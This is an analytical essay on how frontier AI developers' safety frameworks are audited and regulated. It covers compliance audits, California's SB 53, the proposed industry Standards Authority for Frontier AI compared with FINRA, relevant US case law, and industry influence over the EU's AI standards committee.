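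OpenAI then had to apply a less exact standard and decide whether Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Path to Astra* gives no refusal rate that Astra had to reach. A single pass mark might not make sense, because OpenAI also monitors use and restricts access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. But an auditor checking whether OpenAI followed its framework would have to either decide what "sufficiently" means or accept OpenAI's opinion.

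OpenAI also revises its framework. Fortune (2025) reports that until April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The old rule might not have blocked Astra, because the risk a model presents depends on its safeguards as well as its capabilities. The Decoder reports that in the April 2025 update, OpenAI also reserved the option to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk did not increase. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August, two weeks before it declared Astra Critical.

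### Keeping a promise and meeting a standard

A compliance auditor checks whether a company kept its own commitments, while an auditor using an outside standard checks whether the company did enough by a measure someone else wrote. Halden's model stayed under the limit Halden had set for its own cyberattack test, so a compliance auditor would find that Halden kept its commitment. An auditor applying an outside rule that required ten attempts at each network instead of one would expect the same model to fail.

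Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to verify a company's claims and then evaluate its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They also want auditors to choose metrics and criteria themselves where necessary, instead of "simply validating companies' preselected approaches". Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would gain business from more auditing.

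The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier developers. Level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more access to private information, less reliance on company statements and a wider look at the company. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at Levels 3 and 4.

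These levels mostly describe how far to trust a finding and how much of the company it covers, not how strict the criteria are. If an auditor found at level 4 that Halden had followed its own cyberattack test, the public could be almost certain that Halden had done what it promised, even though the test is weak. The public might learn more about the danger from a less thorough audit against a demanding standard.

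Compliance audits can still uncover important failures. In 2024 Anthropic checked its own compliance with its first policy. The results, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes, included a round of evaluations that finished three days late and some evaluations run without basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts. The second lapse, which is also the weakness in Halden's test, could have made a model look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk and began tracking such gaps systematically.

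Anthropic responded to the late evaluations by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six. It said that the extra days had produced better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. That may well be right, but a compliance auditor who later found a five-month gap would have no violation to report, because the audited company had changed the rule.

### When a state enforces the promise

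A company can abandon a voluntary safety framework whenever it wants, but California's SB 53 adds a legal penalty for developers that break their commitments. Before the bill passed, eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reported that it would require large developers to publish how they test their models, what thresholds they set for dangerous capabilities and how they reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a powerful new model, they would also have to publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose whether third parties took part in testing. Anthropic endorsed the bill and noted that the penalties for breaking framework commitments would be monetary.

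SB 53 requires developers to write down thresholds but doesn't specify what those thresholds should be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls this a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. SB 53 also leaves enforcement without a regular auditor. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

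Anthropic says New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) doesn't list the act among the enacted state measures on independent verification. This suggests that New York, like California under SB 53, relies more on publication than on auditors.

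Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits of catastrophic risk assessments from 2028. They warn that states and the federal government have not yet fully established or harmonised the criteria for independent verification. If Illinois auditors have no outside criteria by 2028, they may have little to use except criteria the developers wrote. The audits would then catch careless or dishonest assessments but would leave each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

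An auditor must also know which of a developer's documents the law covers. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the same law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI still treats its Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says it includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Developers have ordinary reasons to separate the documents, since laws define risks differently and change at different times. But if a state enforces only the compliance document, a company can limit that document to modest promises and make its ambitious ones elsewhere, where breaking them would damage only its reputation.

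### The White House Accord

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditing. CNA (2026) reports that, under milestones the White House announced on 3 December, each company agreed to have an outside auditor and a team of its own staff checking the safety of its models by 31 December 2026. The companies also agreed to announce, by the same date, a process for controls that keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.

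By their next deadline, 31 January 2027, they have committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls". They also aim for an independent committee of each company's board to meet by then to review compliance with the Accord.

The word "minimum" suggests a floor for the industry, but "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. If so, the auditor will be checking six different promises. The deadlines also allow a company to hire its auditor a month before its standards are due. The auditor could use that month to push for stricter standards, though a company could equally choose an auditor who already agrees with the standards it has in mind. (Contracts with evaluators who work inside a developer raise further questions about who chooses the tests.)

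### The incentive to promise less

The case for letting developers write their own frameworks is that they can be specific, revise quickly and face penalties if they break a published promise. Anthropic's policy shows the first two advantages. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that ASL-3 security would need roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or related tasks, a detail that few legislators could have supplied. Anthropic also published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. In one, it clarified its threshold for automated AI research after readers noticed an ambiguity, a change that would probably have taken a legislature much longer.

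The third advantage is weaker, however, when a company can quickly change a promise before it would have to break it. Anthropic records that version 2.2, in May 2025, excluded "sophisticated insiders," people who had or could request access to the systems that handle model weights, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic called the revision minor, and the change may have been realistic about what any company could do against its own trusted staff. But it narrowed the standard in the same month that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards and had to start meeting that standard.

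Other amendments are harder to classify. Version 3.0 had a threshold for models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams create chemical or biological weapons with effects far worse than COVID-19. By version 3.4, the model had to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, which sounds harder to reach, but the harm only had to be comparable to COVID-19, which sounds easier. Anthropic said the revision would track the danger better. A compliance auditor would check only against the version in force, and so wouldn't have to decide whether the threshold had become more lenient overall.

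Stricter enforcement can even strengthen the incentive to promise less. Suppose Halden would gain $1 million of business by promising to use ten attempts in all its cyberattack tests, but expects a 20% chance of breaking the promise, for which the fine is $10 million. If investigators catch one breach in ten, the expected fine is 0.2 × 0.1 × $10 million, or $200,000, and the promise is worth making. If annual auditors catch nine in ten, the expected fine rises to $1.8 million, and Halden does better by promising nothing.

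That calculation leaves out two effects of good auditing. Halden might take more care to keep its promise, and customers might pay more for a promise that someone checks. If either effect is large enough, audits will encourage stronger promises. Some evidence suggests that frameworks can spread this way. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, although this is Anthropic's account of its own influence.

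Anthropic has also openly discussed the temptation to promise less. When it wrote version 3.0, it could have made its higher safety levels easy to meet, but it thought this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Instead, it moved the demanding measures into its recommendations for the industry and committed to reporting any gap between those recommendations and its own practice. This is more honest than weakening the definitions of the higher levels, and it gives critics evidence to cite. However, the two approaches could produce the same result in a compliance audit, because failing to follow a recommendation doesn't break a promise.

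An outside minimum standard would prevent developers from promising nothing, while still letting them add their own detailed commitments above it. It would need regular updating, and if it were set too low, companies might treat it as all they had to do. Anthropic accepts that outsiders should judge whether a developer's case for safety is adequate. In June 2026 it proposed that frontier developers answer to a government agency "with the authority to act on the results" of their tests (Anthropic 2026). Developers could still influence an outside minimum if they helped write it, as they might through the planned industry standards authority.

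## How would an industry-run standards authority set the rules?

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body for AI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In July, Hassabis had called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers.

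FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds to write and enforce rules for its members. A government agency can reject or rewrite FINRA's rules, but the current plan for AI includes no such agency.

### What the companies are planning

OpenAI's statement confirmed little beyond the collaboration itself. Most other details come from unnamed sources cited by the news site The Information. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 24 September 2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, also in The Information, reported that their talks began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate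 on testing and auditing.

The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays The Information's report, SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, define how developers' voluntary commitments should work in practice, and set qualifications for independent auditors.

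Defining the commitments could be very useful. OpenAI decided for itself whether Astra's safeguards "sufficiently" reduced the risk of severe harm, and a shared definition would give an auditor a firmer standard to check against. But the companies behind SAFA would help write the definition and help choose who is qualified to apply it.

The working group is still debating whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members of the group think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to run additional evaluations.

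The group hasn't settled who would belong to SAFA either. According to 李's (2026) Chinese account of The Information's report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would also write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluating. Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be included in the first round, though SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. That makes the definition of "frontier" one of the most valuable criteria SAFA would control. A founder could benefit from a high threshold that exempts its own cheaper models, or from a low one that covers a rival's.

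The reports name possible leaders but don't describe board seats or voting rules. The working group reportedly considered two former White House officials for chief executive: Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who led the science and technology office under President Biden. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were reportedly on a shortlist for chair. Potential scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group reportedly hadn't yet approached some of these people, and some may no longer be under consideration.

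Christiano's two positions show that SAFA may be hard to staff. Few people understand frontier evaluations well, and many of them have worked for a developer or an organisation that tests developers' models. SAFA's charter would need to specify which ties disqualify a candidate and which ones the candidate only has to disclose.

Hassabis wrote in July that funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need excellent technical staff and a lot of computing power. It isn't public whether SAFA will follow that proposal. Industry money is less worrying if the companies can't withdraw it. If each company decides every year how much to give, it can punish SAFA for a strict standard by giving less, without voting against the standard.

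On 28 September, Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers and that TNW had not independently verified The Information's story. As of early December, the companies don't appear to have announced a launch, a charter or a chief executive.

### The missing government partner

The companies originally wanted federal oversight. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. Later that month, Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that industry and the administration could soon agree on something like FINRA.

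Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, while 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both accounts could be true. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach consensus within the industry before the government got involved, and some company representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later.

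If the government waits for consensus, any large company that dislikes oversight can delay it by disagreeing. If consensus does come, officials will start from standards the companies have already written, and they will have much less time and knowledge than the companies had.

### How SAFA would differ from the Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to an industry body for AI safety, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes technical guidance, helps its members share information about risks, and supports outside research through the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* says the fund's main focus is new evaluations and better techniques for red teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

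The Forum doesn't license auditors or punish members. 李 describes SAFA as a stronger mechanism that could take part directly in testing and evaluation. It is unclear how the two would divide the work. One person who had worked on Forum matters doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution. Without enforcement powers, SAFA could end up duplicating the Forum.

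### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation, but its power comes from a statute. The Maloney Act of 1938 amended the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets. Federal law now requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join such an association, and FINRA is the only one available to most of them. A firm that FINRA expels therefore usually has to leave the business.

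FINRA's bylaws require its board to have more public governors than industry governors. Public governors can have no material business relationship with a broker. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-sized firm and three from large firms. The board, not the SEC, appoints the public governors.

Outside representation on FINRA's board grew partly because of a scandal. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police the dealers it oversaw, and the association agreed to fill at least half of its board with people from outside the industry.

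FINRA can't put most new rules into force on its own. It files the text with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments. The SEC must approve the rule if it is consistent with the Securities Exchange Act and reject it otherwise. It has 45 days from publication to act, but can extend this to as many as 240 days. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved. Some filings, including many on fees, take effect immediately, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

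Section 19(c) of the Act allows the SEC to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules without waiting for FINRA to propose a change.

In a contested disciplinary case, FINRA's enforcement staff bring a complaint before a panel, usually a hearing officer employed by FINRA and two people with industry experience. The panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm. Either side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has members from inside and outside the industry. A firm that loses there can ask the SEC to review the case afresh and then go to a federal appeals court.

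| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Securities Exchange Act | No statute; private agreement |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Undecided |
| Board | More public than industry governors | No seats or voting rules reported |
| Funding | Mainly fees from members, under rules filed with the SEC | Unconfirmed; Hassabis proposed mostly industry money |
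| New rules | SEC approves or rejects most of them | No government approval |
| Existing rules | SEC can amend or delete them | No government power to amend |
| Discipline | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Powers undefined |
| Appeal | Internal council, SEC, then a federal court | No process reported |

The power to amend a rule is especially important. Suppose SAFA adopted Halden's cyberattack test, with its single attempt at each network. An agency with the SEC's powers could change one attempt to ten and leave everything else in place. Without such an agency, SAFA's founders could keep the limit of one attempt. CAISI could publish a critical report and Congress could pass a law, but neither would be a practical way to fix one number in a technical standard.

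FINRA's design has a weakness that an AI version could share. The supervising agency has to understand a rule before it can improve it, and if the industry has most of the experts, the agency may approve whatever rules it receives. An agency supervising SAFA would need enough technical staff to recognise a weak test, and members of SAFA's working group already doubt that CAISI has enough resources for testing.

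### What US law says about industries that regulate themselves

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a 1935 law partly because it gave some coal producers power over their competitors. Under the law, if the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with unions representing more than half of its miners, the agreement bound the rest of the industry. Justice George Sutherland called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form".

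The coal scheme was nominally optional, but the Court regarded it as coercive because a producer who stayed out paid a 15% tax on its coal, while one who joined got nine-tenths of the tax back. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court allowed a revised scheme in which producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. FINRA and the SEC have a similar arrangement.

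*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* tested how much independence FINRA could have within that arrangement. FINRA had tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine, through a fast procedure that would let the expulsion take effect before the SEC reviewed it. In November 2024, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit found that Alpine was likely to win its argument that expulsion without prior SEC review gave a private body too much unsupervised power. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had passed. The ruling was preliminary, and the court neither held that FINRA was unconstitutional nor stopped the disciplinary case.

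Neither *Carter Coal* nor *Alpine* would apply to SAFA as the companies now plan it, because both cases limit the power a government may give a private body, and SAFA would have no government power. If Congress later required developers to join SAFA or obey its standards, an agency would probably need to be able to reject SAFA's decisions. A heavy tax on developers that didn't join could raise the same problem, as a similar tax did in *Carter Coal*.

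*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) was about competition law. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper teeth whitening in shops and salons, the board sent at least 47 letters telling providers and manufacturers to stop. Non-dentists left the market as a result. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the board of unfair competition.

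States can usually restrict competition without breaking federal antitrust law, and the dental board claimed the same immunity. The Supreme Court ruled that a state board controlled by active members of the trade it regulates has this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or modify them, and not be an active participant in the market.

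SAFA wouldn't be a state agency, so it would have no such protection, and ordinary antitrust law would apply to any agreement among its members. *Dental Examiners* would become relevant if, say, California gave legal force to SAFA's decisions about which models could be sold. If a state official then checked only that SAFA had followed its own procedures, that supervision wouldn't be enough to protect the companies from antitrust law.

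This may help explain why Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that people could see it as "moat digging". An agreement on how to score a test is easier to defend than an agreement on whose models may be sold, but competitors can also use a technical standard to exclude a rival. Antitrust law is one of the few outside checks that would apply to SAFA from the start. If Congress grants a waiver, it would be reasonable to demand in return that an agency have the power to amend SAFA's standards.

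### Speed, expertise and common rules

SAFA's supporters can point out that the alternative may be no common rules. Tam notes in *United States* that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, incident reporting and evaluations before release, but none has become law. Illinois won't require its annual audits until 2028. Three companies could agree within a few months on a form for reporting incidents, and even a mediocre form would let researchers compare accidents across developers.

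A voluntary body can move quickly, but nothing requires it to. The Frontier Model Forum has existed since 2023, and its founders still judge their models against separate safety frameworks. SAFA would be more convincing on speed if it published deadlines for adopting particular standards.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the voluntary White House Accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it leaves questions unanswered. Voluntary standards can also have some legal force, because the FTC can bring a deception case against a developer that publicly promises to follow a standard and secretly doesn't. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC has already begun investigating several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices. But a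 deception case depends on a false statement, so the FTC couldn't bring one against a developer for accurately claiming to meet a weak standard.

Expertise is a better argument for SAFA than speed, because SAFA could pool what the companies' engineers have learned, which no single outsider could do. As with a single developer, that expertise is much more useful for designing methods than for setting pass marks. SAFA could therefore ask company experts to draft the methods and have people without a stake in the result set the pass marks.

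Congress could raise more money for testing without giving the industry control of the tests. It funds the SEC partly by charging fees on securities transactions, and it could charge AI developers to pay for a larger CAISI. The companies might still prefer SAFA because it could offer higher salaries and buy computing power more quickly. Those are real advantages, but the government could give CAISI some of the same freedom.

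Common rules would also make it harder for one developer to loosen its threshold just before a launch, because it would need the agreement of the other SAFA members. The members could still loosen the threshold together, and that might be harder for outsiders to spot because there would no longer be a stricter rival to compare them with.

### Weak minimums and small rivals

SAFA's voting rules will partly determine how strict a shared standard is. Suppose Halden and two competitors are writing a cyberattack test that a model passes by scoring below 50%. Halden will accept only one attempt at each network, the second developer will accept up to four, and the third up to ten. If all three must agree, the test will allow one attempt, and Halden's model should pass with a score of about 20%. If two votes are enough, the test will allow four attempts, and the same model should fail with about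 59%.

But Halden can leave a voluntary body after losing a vote. The other two might then accept a single attempt to keep Halden in, especially if they are proud of having the whole industry as members. A brokerage firm that loses a vote at FINRA can't escape the rule as easily, because it must be a member to stay in business.

Members would have some reasons to set a demanding minimum standard. A serious accident at one developer could bring public anger and tough new laws for all of them, so each has an interest in its rivals' safety. A careful developer would also lose less business by taking precautions if its competitors had to take them too. I expect these incentives to work best for cheap precautions, such as reporting incidents, and worst for rules that could block a valuable launch.

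Critics also worry that SAFA could be too strict with its founders' competitors. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. Cohere competes with all three founders, so Gomez has his own interest in the matter, but SAFA's rules would need to take interests like his into account.

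In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". He also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable because cheaper models are catching up. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail leading closed American models by just over four months. A standard that delayed open-weight models by another few months could be worth a lot to the companies that wrote it.

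Even a standard that treats everyone alike can hurt small developers more than large ones. If the required tests cost $5 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05% of its revenue on them, while a company with revenue of $50 million spends 10%. SAFA could reduce the problem by charging fees in proportion to revenue and by testing only models that are capable of serious harm. It shouldn't exempt a dangerous model because its developer is small, since the developer's size doesn't reduce the harm an attack would do. Small developers and open-weight developers would still have good reason to ask for votes on where to set the capability threshold.

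### Would SAFA replace public rules?

Legislators may feel less pressure to act if an industry body appears to have the problem under control. Congress could go further and override state rules with a federal law, relying on SAFA to fill the gap. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

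SAFA's founders can reply that they want public rules too. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments, place outside evaluators inside AI companies and let the government halt development of models too powerful to contain easily. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he also called for developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train future ones. These obligations would be costly for Anthropic, which had become a public company two weeks earlier, so SAFA is hard to dismiss as merely the company's way of avoiding legislation.

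A company can sincerely want a binding law and still benefit from writing the standards that the law enforces. If Congress required every developer to pass a "recognised" evaluation and SAFA decided what "recognised" meant, its founders would have more influence than if the test were voluntary.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom unveiled recommendations on 18 November that would have the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. If California adopts the recommendations, SAFA could still propose detailed test methods for meeting the standards, and the state could refuse any method that made the standards too easy to meet.

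## Do balanced committees keep industry from controlling AI standards?

The European Union already splits the work of setting AI standards between government and industry, much as the California proposal would. Its AI Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in schools, workplaces and courts, and leaves much of the technical detail to private standards committees, whose members include companies that build AI. The usual safeguard is balance, a rule that no single interest group should control the result.

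### How a committee's text gets legal force

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, but it doesn't say what level is acceptable. A harmonised standard is meant to turn requirements like this into steps a company can follow.

The process begins when the European Commission asks one of Europe's standards organisations for a standard. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI is JTC 21, and according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. Experts write the drafts in working groups. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then vote on it.

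The European Commission described the remaining steps in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Commission staff check the standard against the law. If they are satisfied, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object that the standard falls short, and the Commission can respond by restricting or withdrawing the citation.

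A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance some other way, but few will want the extra work and uncertainty. For most high-risk systems, the company also assesses its own compliance, so it can end up judging its product against a standard that its employees helped write.

Most of these standards don't exist yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Partly because of the delay, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the first standard the Commission cited was EN 18286 on quality management, which covers the internal procedures providers use to keep their systems compliant. The rest were still in development in October. WITNESS, a human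 rights group that takes part in the drafting, expects them by early 2027 (*The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written*, 2026).

Delays to the standards have helped every company that the high-risk rules will bind, whether or not anyone intended them. Opponents of strict standards can gain by prolonging an argument as well as by winning it. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, though it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. A firm date for stepping in would have given opponents less to gain from delay.

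### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, tried to build one for its report *Bias baked in* (2025). The group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added people whom others had described as members, and checked sources such as conference profiles. It also interviewed more than ten people involved in European AI standards, several of them anonymously.

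Of the 143 people the group found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, or 55% in total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for US companies, including four for Microsoft and four for IBM.

The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts, so the group's sample is incomplete. If the true total was 200 and none of the 57 missing experts worked for companies or consultancies, the industry share would be 39%. If all 57 did, it would be about 68%. The group saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. That seems too confident, because consultants, unlike most civil servants, can use membership to attract clients.

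In their statement to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC addressed openness but not the complaint about numbers. They pointed to the public enquiry, a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness, and said these efforts went beyond what was customary for other standards. The Commission answered the complaint about numbers by citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Two months before that survey, the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

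Both counts could be right. If the 24 consultants in the campaign group's sample called themselves independent, the industry share would fall from 55% to 38%, giving everyone else a comfortable majority. Outsiders can't check this because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login. Even the Commission officials with access can see only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them, so the Commission can't verify its own claim that the committee is balanced.

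### What a seat is worth

Neither count measures influence. The experts write the text, but national delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on drafts. The EU funds four organisations to represent the neglected interests of small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but these organisations cannot vote.

Industry has a majority on the national committees that brief those delegations, wherever Corporate Europe Observatory could find figures. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 listed members came from industry. In the UK, industry made up over half of the committee's 89 members, and two members came from civil society. A multinational can join the committee in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made similar points and seemed to have reached a consensus, but they all had the same line manager.

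Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, according to the same study. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed on, but the person who leads the committee also helps it reach that position.

Equal seats wouldn't remove the difference in how much time members can spend on a standard. Suppose a committee on cyberattack tests gives an AI developer and a consumer group one seat each. The developer pays three engineers to work on the standard full-time, for a total of about 120 hours a week. The consumer group can spare one person for half a day a week. The developer can bring a complete draft to the first meeting, along with test results that support it, while the consumer group is still learning the procedure. A representative of a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents.

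The first draft of a standard matters because later discussion tends to be about amending it. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, explained that companies submit their internal policies as drafting material. The closer the standard stays to those policies, the less it costs the companies to comply. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Even a balanced committee of a hundred could therefore have five drafters who all come from developers.

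Travel adds to the problem, since experts usually pay for it themselves. Much of the drafting also begins in a global committee run by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which European consumer and worker groups have no automatic right to attend. More than a third of JTC 21's planned standards closely resembled ISO-IEC texts. Following both committees would roughly double a small group's costs. The Commission gives the European Trade Union Confederation an average of €366,000 a year for standards work in all fields, not only AI.

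But industry doesn't always get its way. US technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. The same Microsoft employee edited both that standard and the European one. But ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who sat on both committees said the international definition would have let companies weigh those rights against profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote a new one, EN 18286, after more than a year's delay.

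Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference in the working groups too. The small-business organisation, not Microsoft or IBM, led the group that drafted EN 18286. But the best-documented defeat for the large companies depended on a public authority's power to reject the committee's work.

### Testing the usual safeguards

The United States has more explicit rules on balance than JTC 21 appears to have. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that accredits standards developers, sets out its rules in its *Essential Requirements*. Circular A-119, from the White House Office of Management and Budget, tells federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless the voluntary standards would be unlawful or impractical to use. For its standards to qualify, a body must be open and balanced,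 follow due process, seek consensus and hear appeals.

ANSI's traditional benchmark for balance is that no interest group should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard, or a majority on any other committee. In the JTC 21 sample, corporations held 38% of the places, which would exceed the limit for safety standards but not the limit for other standards. Whether that share met the benchmark would therefore depend on whether a standard on a subject like biased hiring software counts as a safety standard.

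The definition of an interest group matters just as much. ANSI normally separates producers from users, so companies that build AI and companies that buy it can count as different groups. Suppose a committee on cyberattack tests has four developers, four business customers and four members from universities and consumer groups. No group has more than a third of the seats. But if the customers have built products on the developers' models, they may also oppose a test that could take those models off the market. Developers and customers could then approve Halden's single attempt per network by eight votes to four.

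ANSI has a separate rule against dominance, which it defines by influence and leverage as well as by numbers. This rule could apply to the seven colleagues with one manager. However, ANSI requires a test for dominance only when someone affected complains in writing, and that person needs to know who works for whom. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation, and consultants don't have to name their clients.

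Consensus protects a committee's minority better than a simple majority vote does. ANSI requires more than a bare majority, though not unanimity, and also a serious attempt to resolve objections. A determined consumer group could use these rules to delay a weak test, but a developer could also use them to delay a strong one, and it usually has the resources to keep objecting for longer.

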